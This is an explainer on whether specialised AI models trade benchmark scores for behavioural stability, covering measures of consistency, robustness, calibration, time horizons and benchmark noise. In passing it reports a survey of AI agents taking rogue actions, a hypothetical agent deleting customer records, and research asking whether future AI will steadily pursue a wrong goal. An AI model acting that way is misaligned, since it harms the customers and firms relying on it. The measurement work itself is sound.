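# Benchmark performance and behavioural stability in specialised and general AI models

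## What is being compared, and why people expect a trade-off

Developers train a general AI model on broad data to handle many kinds of task, usually by following written instructions. They train or adapt a specialised model for a single domain or task, such as answering medical questions or sorting invoices. Researchers mostly rank models by benchmark score, the average success rate on a fixed set of test tasks. People who use models in practice also care about how consistently they behave, including whether the same request gets the same result from one day to the next and whether failures occur where someone is checking for them. Many software vendors and analysts, and some researchers, believe that specialised models behave more consistently than general ones but handle fewer tasks and fall short of the top benchmark scores. Other researchers believe that large general models do better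 on both benchmarks and consistency.

### How a model gets its abilities, and its score

Most of the dispute concerns language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are numerical values. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Training even a modest model takes a lot of computation. According to *Zia LLM*, a product page from the business-software company Zoho, training the company's 7-billion-parameter model took 50 days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. It is the largest of three models trained on between 2 and 4 trillion tokens.

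A common way to make a specialised model is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Researchers there continued training Llama 2, a general model from Meta, on just under 50 billion tokens, nearly all of them from medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. They then fine-tuned the result on practice questions from the medical tests they planned to report. The larger of their two models answered 70.2% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A benchmark score like this is the share of right answers, usually from one pass through the questions, and does not show which answers would change on a second pass.

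A model can give different answers to the same request. When it writes, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and found that the models still often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. Tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, and the number of other requests a server is handling, can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

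### Size and scope

Size means the number of parameters. There is no agreed line between small and large models, but *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, gives a practical definition: a small model fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that included most models under 10 billion parameters. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested small models on command-line work, used the same threshold for 2026. Parameter count is only a rough guide, since some models use only part of their parameters at each step.

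Scope means the range of work a model is for. Playtech.ro's *Modelele AI mici contra giganților* ("Small AI models against the giants"), a Romanian explainer, notes that a fairly small model can be a generalist and a very large one can be adapted to a precise activity. The Apertus family has examples of all four combinations of size and scope. Apertus is a general model that comes in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and in *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both on the same medical corpus.

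| Combination | In the Apertus family | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Small and general | Apertus-8B-Instruct | Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) |
| Small and specialised | Apertus-8B-MeditronFO | Google's MedGemma 4B |
| Large and specialised | Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | EPFL's Meditron-70B |
| Large and general | Apertus-70B-Instruct | Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct |

Medical fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's average score on several medical benchmarks from 47.2% to 53.8%. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran those tests at temperature zero and reported accuracy, so the gain is evidence of better medical answers, but stability was not measured. The models still allow useful comparisons. Comparing the two general versions isolates the effect of size, and comparing an Apertus model with its own medical version isolates the effect of scope. The small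 medical version and the large general one differ in both, so a difference in stability between them could not be attributed to size or scope alone.

Articles for business readers often treat small models and specialised models as the same thing. Business Standard's *Why enterprises in India are choosing smaller AI models over frontier LLMs* defines large models as general-purpose and small ones as "designed for narrower objectives", which excludes small general-purpose models like Phi-4-Mini. In TechRadar's *Domain-specific AI models are the future of enterprise ROI*, an executive at the consultancy Altimetrik recommends "smaller" domain models but suggests building them on a base of 50 to 70 billion parameters, at least five times the Nvidia researchers' limit for a small model.

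### What stability means

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's refund agent, a language model that answers customers and can issue refunds. Given the same refund request five times, with the same wording and policy, the agent approves it three times and denies it twice. Customers in identical circumstances then get opposite answers, and the airline faces complaints and perhaps a lawsuit. The agent lacks consistency, which means giving the same outcome when the same task runs again under the same conditions.

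A benchmark score cannot show this. If the agent scores 60%, it may succeed every time on one fixed group of requests, in which case the airline can learn which ones they are and send the rest to staff. Or it may have a 60% chance of success on each request, in which case it handles no group of requests reliably and the airline cannot sort them this way.

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when wording, format, tools or data change. The refund agent is not robust if it handles "Can I get a refund?" but fails on "I'd like my money back", or if it misreads departure dates after the booking database changes its date format from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025.

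Predictability means that a user can tell from the model's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. If the agent is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence, and clearly less often when it reports 50%, the airline can let it act on the confident cases and pass the others to a person to decide, which is called deferral. If the agent reports 90% for everything, the airline cannot tell which cases to defer.

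The remaining part of stability is sameness across versions. A provider may replace the model behind its service with a newer one, and an agent that approved a certain kind of refund in spring may refuse it in autumn although the airline has changed nothing. Rabanser and colleagues do not list this as a separate dimension. They list safety instead, meaning how much harm a failure does.

None of the four is the same as being correct. An agent that refuses every refund request is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong whenever a refund is due. Not everyone wants more of all four, either, since a brainstorming tool should give different ideas on different days.

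### The claim, and who makes it

The strongest argument for specialised models is that a model confined to one well-defined job will behave more steadily than a larger general model, because less in it can go wrong. On this view, its lower scores on broad benchmarks reflect abilities the job doesn't require, so the buyer loses nothing that matters.

In Observer's *As Google, OpenAI and Meta Push A.I. Agents, Enterprises Need Models* (2026), a writer from Campfire, which sells accounting software built on AI, points out that five versions of a sales email may all be useful, but a company that categorises the same Uber ride 500 times wants the same answer every time. Campfire's engineers have a language model write a program that does the categorising, and the program always gives the same output for the same input. This method does not depend on the size or scope of the model. Some of the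 steadiness that companies report from their AI systems will come from ordinary code of this kind.

*Small-model approach could be more effective*, published in EPFL's magazine in March 2025, asserts that small language models are "more reliable and secure than their large counterparts", mainly because they draw on a limited dataset. General models learn from the open internet, and the EPFL researcher Nicolas Flammarion told the magazine that a large share of what is there is toxic, dangerous or incorrect. By this argument, restricting a model to checked documents keeps such material out of its answers.

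"Small" in that argument refers to the dataset. EPFL's writers describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and a language model composes an answer from them, and they recommend combining the limited dataset with a chatbot trained on large models. They are therefore defending a narrow set of sources, which a model of any size could consult. Their lead example, Meditron, also fits the headline badly. They describe it as relying exclusively on verified medical datasets, but it began as Llama 2, which had already learned from general text, and the version named in the 2023 paper's title has 70 billion parameters. Hernández Cano and colleagues themselves advised against medical use without much more testing, including randomised controlled trials. "Reliable" in the article means that the content is true. The writers support this claim with Meditron's results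 on medical exams, which do not show whether the model answers the same way twice. EPFL releases Meditron openly and has no sales to protect, though it is praising its own laboratories' work.

The trade press tends to argue that specialised models are more stable because they work within tighter limits. In Computer Weekly's *Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, Joel Carusone argues that a general model has more room for error because it links so many different pieces of information. A task-specific model has a narrow scope and restricted access to data, so he says it behaves more predictably and delivers "more consistent outcomes". Restricted access is a real protection, but it is a feature of the system around the model, and an IT department can restrict a large general model's permissions just as well. Supporting the claim about consistent outcomes would require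 a comparison of narrow and general models on repeated tasks, which Carusone does not offer. His only figure comes from a survey in which 80% of firms had found AI agents taking rogue actions. He is an executive at NinjaOne, which sells software for managing companies' computers and devices.

Other companies with a commercial interest make similar claims. *Why smaller AI models are gaining ground in enterprise software* (Khaleej Times, 2026) lists predictability and control among the reasons for a shift to small specialised models. Its main source is Hyther Nizam, who runs the Middle East and Africa business of Zoho, a company that builds its own models of 1.3, 2.6 and 7 billion parameters into its products. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, presents small models as a route to "reliable, deterministic outcomes". The advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 organisations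 would use small task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models, partly because general models become less accurate when a task depends on the context of a particular business. Gartner's *Domain-Specific Language Models* also promises "consistently higher reliability" than general models in critical workflows, on a page that invites technology vendors to pay for Gartner's guidance.

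Some researchers also support the part of the claim about size. The Nvidia group argues that most subtasks in AI agents call for models that are "efficient, predictable, and inexpensive", but Nvidia publishes small models itself and the paper has no new measurements of stability. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) presents data showing that larger models start a response with more knowledge but lose accuracy faster as it goes on, because one invented fact makes the next more likely. Kushal Chakrabarti works alone at a small company, and he measured errors within a single long answer, not whether a second answer would match the first.

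### The opposing view, and what the evidence has to settle

The opposing view is that there is no trade-off, because larger models are both more capable and more stable. The Nvidia researchers raise the capability claim as an objection to their own position, stating that a large model will always outperform a small one of the same generation on any single language task. The argument for stability is that a model that is always right is also always consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time, so concerns about stability should disappear as models approach perfect scores.

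Rabanser and colleagues accept that reasoning only at the limit of perfect performance. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and as long as they fail sometimes, two models with equal scores can fail in very different ways. But measurements of imperfect models also support the opposing side. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six versions of Qwen3, a general model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by asking each the same questions in different words. The larger versions were more accurate, and their answers changed less with the wording. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, yet the larger model's robustness was 78% and the smaller one's was 56%.

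These results concern size and come from general models, so they don't show whether specialisation makes a model steadier. Testing that requires comparing specialised and general models of the same size. *PhantomBench* (2026) provides limited evidence of this kind. It asked models about things that do not exist and counted how often they invented an answer when they should have declined. Google's general Gemma 3 4B invented an answer 90.13% of the time, compared with 47.22% for MedGemma 4B, its medical counterpart of the same size. However, domain-specialised versions of a model from the French company Mistral invented answers more often than the original. It is therefore unclear whether specialisation steadies models in general or only some models after some kinds of training.

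Model size may affect reliability even when scope is fixed. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) measured how reliably models complete each step of a longer task. Larger models were generally more reliable, but there were many exceptions. On an order-processing task, for example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was at least as reliable as the 14-billion-parameter version.

The answer may also differ between aspects of stability. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones, and their stated confidence matched their results more closely. But smaller models were often equally or more consistent. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to attempt a task.

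## How performance and stability are measured

A benchmark score usually comes from one run per task, so it mixes how many tasks the model can solve at all with how dependably it solves them. Testers can separate the two by running each task several times and calculating its success rate, p, the number of successes divided by the number of runs. Most measures of stability are based on p.

### Consistency

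If a model solves a task with success rate p, its result varies from run to run with a variance of p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². Their outcome consistency is the mean of that quantity over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

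A task contributes 1 if the model always solves it and 0 if the model solves it half the time. The refund agent approved a request in three out of five runs, so if approval was correct, p is 0.6 and the request contributes 0.04. Outside readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier preprint of the paper, so consistency figures quoted from that version may not match the published ones.

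Researchers also use pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on a task in all of k independent runs. If the model's chance of success on a single run is p, pass^k for that task is p^k, and pass^k for a benchmark is the mean over its tasks. A less strict measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs, or 1 − (1 − p)^k.

These measures can diverge widely. Suppose Model A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while Model B always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

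| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| pass^5 (success in all five runs) | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) | over 0.99 | 0.70 |

Model A scores ten points higher than Model B on a leaderboard, but it has only a one-in-three chance of completing any given task five times in a row. To match Model B's pass^5 of 0.70, it would need to succeed on about 93% of runs, since 0.93^5 ≈ 0.70. Which model is better depends on the job. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones should prefer Model A, which almost always succeeds within five tries. An airline that sends the first answer straight to the customer may prefer Model B if the airline can identify the 30% of requests that Model B fails and send them to its staff.

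In real tests too, models can do well on average without succeeding in every run. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models by having each run a simulated cross-border shop over a long period. The strongest models more than doubled their starting capital on average. But 51% of all runs lost money, and only four of the 15 models kept their starting capital intact in every trial.

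A model can have high outcome consistency because it consistently fails. If it fails every task on every run, p = 0 throughout, and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so it gets a perfect score. Weak models that solve some tasks can also score high. The mean of the squares of a set of numbers is never smaller than the square of their mean, so a model with benchmark score s must have an outcome consistency of at least (2s − 1)². A model that scores 5% has a consistency of at least 0.81, however erratic it is on the few tasks it sometimes solves, while a model that scores 50% can have any consistency from 0 to 1. Model A's consistency of 0.36 is the lowest that its score allows.

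Rabanser and colleagues probably met this effect in their own data. One of their two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Some models became more consistent as the GAIA questions got harder, which the researchers think is probably because these models failed the hard ones every time. Their finding that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones therefore needs to be checked against how many tasks each model could solve. The pass^k measure avoids this problem by giving 0 to a model that always fails, but it then measures capability as well as consistency. It is safest to report a consistency score next to the benchmark score.

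Two runs can also reach the same result through different actions, which makes an agent harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency by comparing the actions in every pair of runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of frequencies. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Both versions average the distance over all pairs and subtract the average from 1.

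Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, checks the policy and issues the refund, but on the next run checks the policy before looking up the booking. The first version gives 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second version gives 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, because turning one order into the other takes two edits in a list of three actions. The models in the study scored much higher on the mix of actions than on their order.

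Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside software. For each of these, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average the ratios and raise e to the negative of that average. If each standard deviation is half the mean, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61. Resource consistency can matter to a company even when every answer is right. One of the paper's examples is an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one request and 50,000 on an identical one.

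The paper's combined consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. A model can therefore lose points for solving a task in several valid ways, so outcome consistency alone is more useful to a reader who cares only about answers. Some tests of hosted models are stricter and count two runs as the same only if their text matches exactly.

### Robustness

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues run the tasks under normal conditions, change something that should not matter, and run them again:

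robustness = accuracy under the change ÷ baseline accuracy, with a maximum of 1

Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. It is measured for three kinds of change. In the test of robustness to faults, a fifth of the agent's calls to outside software are made to go wrong, mostly with time-outs and server errors, and the agent can retry. In the test of robustness to the environment, fields are renamed and the formats of dates and times are changed. In the test of robustness to wording, a language model writes five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments.

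Most models scored close to 1 on the fault and format tests, so those tests did little to separate them, but the wording test did. The researchers note that their changes cover only a small part of what happens in real systems, where a whole database may be reorganised.

The ratio can make a weak model look robust, because a drop from 10% to 9% gives the same 0.90 as a drop from 90% to 81%. It also compares two averages, so it misses changes on individual tasks that cancel out. If rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, even though the results of twenty tasks have changed.

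*Same Question, Different Answers* avoids this by following each question separately. For the paper, a University of Maryland group had a language model reword questions from four benchmarks. They kept a rewording only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original and passed two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators then read about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that both versions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The group also switched off random word choice, so that any change in the answer would come from the wording.

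Three of their measures are especially useful here:

- The flip rate takes the questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording and gives the share for which its most common result across all wordings is wrong.
- Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording.
- Strict accuracy is the share that it answers correctly in every wording.

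Suppose a model is asked ten questions, each in five wordings. It gets six right in every wording, three right in only some wordings, and one wrong in all of them. Its strict accuracy is 60% and its best-case accuracy is 90%. An ordinary benchmark uses a single wording of each question, so it could give any score between the two, depending on which wordings its writers chose. The Maryland group calls the difference between best-case and strict accuracy the reliability gap.

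Average accuracy can hide how much a model's results vary with the wording of a question. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered differently worded versions of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. Scoring each question by its most common result across wordings, instead of its result on the original wording, changed accuracy by only half a percentage point. Yet the two results differed on about 16% of the questions, and about 31% of the questions had conflicting results across wordings.

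Best-case and strict accuracy both depend on the number of wordings tested. Adding wordings never lowers best-case accuracy, since the model needs to answer only one correctly, and never raises strict accuracy, since it must answer all of them correctly. Figures from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of wordings, just as pass^5 is not comparable with pass^8.

Here too, a model's score can stay steady because it gets almost every answer wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the smallest version of Qwen3 had an accuracy of 0.0% on the original wording and an average of 0.0% across the rewordings.

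### Confidence and harm

Rabanser and colleagues test predictability by asking an agent, after a task, to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it succeeded. Better methods exist, but many require a model's internal probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models generally withhold. The researchers compute three scores from the ratings.

Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. The researchers sort the tasks into bands by confidence and find the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each band. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. If a coding agent claims 90% confidence in its bug reports and only 55% of them are right, that band has a gap of 0.35.

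Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence ratings than failures, regardless of the exact numbers. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher rating. A model that chooses its ratings at random scores about 0.5.

The Brier score combines both qualities. With c as the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y as the result, 1 or 0:

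Brier score = 1 − the mean of (c − y)²

(In other fields the Brier score is usually the mean itself, so that lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 to make higher better.)

A perfectly calibrated model can still give confidence ratings that don help users choose which answers to check. If Model A solves 80% of its tasks and gives 80% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is 0.84. If Model B solves 70% of its tasks, and gives 100% confidence on those and 0% on the rest, its calibration, discrimination and Brier score are all 1, and the user can see exactly which tasks to hand to a person. If Model B instead gave 70% confidence on every task, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would fall to 0.79, below Model A's. In the Princeton tests, recent models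 had become better calibrated, but on GAIA their discrimination had barely improved and in some cases had got worse.

Errors in the benchmark distort these scores. The study's other benchmark was τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service conversations. Earlier research had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. A wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident, and calibration improved noticeably on the cleaned set.

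The safety score combines compliance and harm severity. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the tasks with violations, each weighted from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1 for a high-severity one. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average weight.

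Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average because the worst harms are rare, and an average makes rare events almost invisible. If one agent deletes a customer's records in 1% of its tasks, with a weight of 1, and another commits a minor breach in 4% of its tasks, with a weight of 0.25, both get a safety score of 0.99. Averaging that score with consistency, robustness and predictability could even raise the first agent's total. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate reason for concern, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. The safety scores also have a weakness, because a language model determines what counts as a violation.

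The overall score is the unweighted average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, with predictability measured by the Brier score. This average is of limited use for a model that fails every task and always reports zero confidence, because its outcome consistency and Brier score are both 1 and its robustness is undefined (0 divided by 0). The researchers advise users to look at the individual scores that matter for their application.

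### Steady errors and erratic errors

Another way to study stability is to split a model's errors into a steady part and a varying part. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that typical answer. Hägele and colleagues want to know whether future AI systems will do harm by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically, which would appear as variance. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

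error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

The result runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when all its error comes from variation.

With squared error, a pass-or-fail task with success rate p has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Model A has an error of 0.20 on each task, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. Model B has a larger error, 0.30, but all of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the average variance.

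Although the two measures share an ingredient, they can rank models in opposite orders. The following numbers are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The larger model makes a quarter as many errors, and its results vary less from run to run. Its error-incoherence is still more than twice as high, because most of the steady mistakes are gone and erratic ones make up a larger share of those that remain. Hägele and colleagues report that larger models had higher error-incoherence than smaller ones in several settings, but this does not by itself mean that the larger models were less consistent.

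The variance helps predict whether the same request will get the same result tomorrow. The error-incoherence helps in deciding whether to run the model several times and combine the answers, because combining them averages out erratic errors but not steady ones.

Hägele and colleagues collect at least 30 answers per question. On their two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also change the worked examples in the prompt between answers, so the variance they measure there includes some sensitivity to the prompt, which Rabanser and colleagues would count under robustness. Measuring bias requires a correct answer. The open-ended questions about AI safety have none, so the team converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures only how widely those lists are scattered.

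### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a fixed level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, also gives an 80% horizon.

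METR first times people with the relevant expertise on each task. It then runs each model on the task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

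On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.58, which means that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The 50% horizon was the highest METR had recorded, but the 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Buyers who could accept a 50% failure rate therefore had reason to upgrade, but the new model offered little improvement to those who needed an 80% success rate.

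An 80% horizon sets a higher bar for success but does not measure consistency. At a given task length, a model can reach 80% by solving each task in 80% of attempts, like Model A, or by always solving 80% of the tasks and never solving the rest. METR's curve would be the same in both cases.

METR has since changed its set of tasks. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR (2026) attributed the resulting changes in models' horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Horizons from the two versions should therefore not be compared, and the figures for Opus 4.5 above come from the original. That version had few long tasks, and the upper end of the uncertainty range for the model's 50% horizon was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise.

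Small differences in time horizon mean little, even on a single set of tasks. METR (2026) advised against caring whether a model is just below the leader or 10% or 20% above the previous best. It also warned that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. The original tasks were mostly software and research. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A general model's published horizon is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do a particular narrow job.

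Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR's update includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. In one test, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

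The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart overstates what models can do in real research. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolating the chart would predict. He attributes this partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam is comparing a benchmark with OpenAI's records of its own work, so some of the gap may come from different ways of judging success.

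METR's later figures support broad statements about leading general models on software tasks, such as that one model handles tasks several times longer than another at the same success rate. They do not support fine rankings or forecasts for other kinds of work. They also cannot show whether specialised models are more stable, because they cover leading general-purpose models.

### How noisy the measurements are

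All of these measures are estimates, and small samples distort them. If testers run Model A five times on each task, as Rabanser and colleagues did with real models, it will succeed all five times on about a third of the tasks and look perfectly consistent on those tasks. Its outcome consistency, averaged over many tasks, will be about 0.49 instead of the true 0.36, because chance makes the observed success rates more extreme than the real ones. With 30 runs the estimate would be about 0.38. Model B gets 1.00 however many runs there are, so having few runs makes the erratic model look closer to the steady one than it is.

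Scores also vary more by chance when a benchmark has fewer tasks. On the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept from τ-bench, Model A's score from a single pass would typically fall about eight points above or below 80%. A five-point gap between two models on a set of that size may be due to chance alone.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reliability in tests of people, and both have counterparts in tests of models. Test-retest reliability is high if someone who takes the same test again gets the same result, which corresponds to consistency in a model. Parallel-forms reliability is high if two versions of a test that should measure the same thing agree, which corresponds to robustness to wording.

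In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured test-retest and parallel-forms reliability using one kind of choice. They offered a model either a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units of play money) or a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They presented each of the eleven guaranteed amounts 50 times and worked out the amount at which the model valued the two options equally. For test-retest reliability, they measured how much that amount varied between runs. For parallel-forms reliability, they measured how much it changed when they altered details that should not matter, such as the order of the options.

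The spread between runs was 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and no more than 0.034 for the other three leading models in the comparison. The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but a larger spread means less stability, so it was the least stable by this measure. Opus 5 was also the most sensitive to presentation. Its break-even amount changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven amounts together or one at a time, while the break-even amounts for the other three models did not change.

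Here too, stability is different from quality. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they tend to calculate expected payoffs and choose the option with the larger one. Such a model will choose this way just as consistently when its user would rather be cautious. The studies also used different temperatures. Mikaelson and colleagues ran their models at 1, while Rabanser and colleagues used zero, which they acknowledge may make agents look more reliable than they would be in practice.

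A further source of noise is the software around the model. An agent needs a program, often called a scaffold, that keeps track of the task, gives the model its tools and turns its text into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks to find out which rankings would survive a change of tasks or scaffold. By reliability they mean the dependability of a ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, and not the steadiness of a model. They calculate it by dividing the variation that reflects real differences between models by that variation plus the noise:

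reliability = M / (M + I/n + S/s + R/(n × s))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. I is the variation due to some models suiting certain tasks, S is the variation due to some models suiting certain scaffolds, and R is the remaining variation. The benchmark has n tasks and s scaffolds.

Rankings of model and scaffold combinations were very dependable, with reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models across scaffolds were less reliable, at between 0.15 and 0.84 depending on the benchmark. Changing the scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without raising its overall score.

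A longer test does not fix this, because adding tasks shrinks the I/n and R/(n × s) terms in the formula but leaves S/s unchanged. If M and S are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks raised the projected reliability of a general ranking more, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

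Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, and they warn that a different scaffold could produce a different pattern of stability. The same caution applies when a specialised model running in its vendor's software is compared with a general model running in a standard test program. The comparison can show which product works better, but the difference may come from the software rather than the models.

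## Theoretical arguments for and against a trade-off

The studies described so far mostly measured general models, so arguments about specialised ones rely heavily on theory. Some concern size and others concern scope, and in several, "reliability" means accuracy.

### Dividing a fixed capacity

A model has a limited number of parameters, and if it learns many tasks, those tasks have to share them. A model of the same size that learns a single task can use all its parameters for that task, so it should do the task better.

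Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, turn this intuition into a formula. Four of the five researchers work at Aia Context, a company in São Luís, Brazil. They take the word "monotropic" from a theory of autistic attention and apply it to language models that developers deliberately confine to one domain. For a fixed computing budget B, they conjecture that

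R × C ≤ f(B)

Here C (capability) is the range of domains a model covers, R (reliability) is its accuracy within those domains, and f is a function that increases with the budget. The paper gives no proof and describes finding one as an open problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that f(B) is 4 and that C counts domains. A model that covers ten domains can then be at most 40% accurate in them, and a model that covers five can be at most 80% accurate. A model that covers four can be perfect, so narrowing it to one domain gains nothing. If a larger budget raises f(B) to 10, a model can cover all ten domains perfectly. The conjecture therefore favours specialised models only when both models have the same budget and the limit is tight. Leitão Filho and colleagues go further and suggest that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on structural mechanics would beat a general 100-billion-parameter model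 on structural problems. That does not follow from the formula, because the two budgets differ, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it.

The premise about sharing is also weaker than it looks, because real domains overlap. In a related proposition, the researchers assume that domains are largely independent, so that learning one does not help with another. But grammar and arithmetic are useful in most domains, and the researchers themselves note that a general model may transfer some of what it learns about beams to plates, while a model trained only on beams cannot.

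Their evidence is Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million parameters that they trained from scratch on 60,000 computer-generated problems, written in Portuguese, about how power-transmission shafts bend and wear out. On 6,000 held-out problems, it scored 100% on automatic checks of the structure and numbers in its answers, although at the hardest level it ended its answer correctly only 85% of the time. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and practising engineers may phrase their questions differently. Mini-Enedina shows that a tiny specialised model can be accurate on its own kind of problem, but a general model fine-tuned on the same data might have done as well, and the team did not test one.

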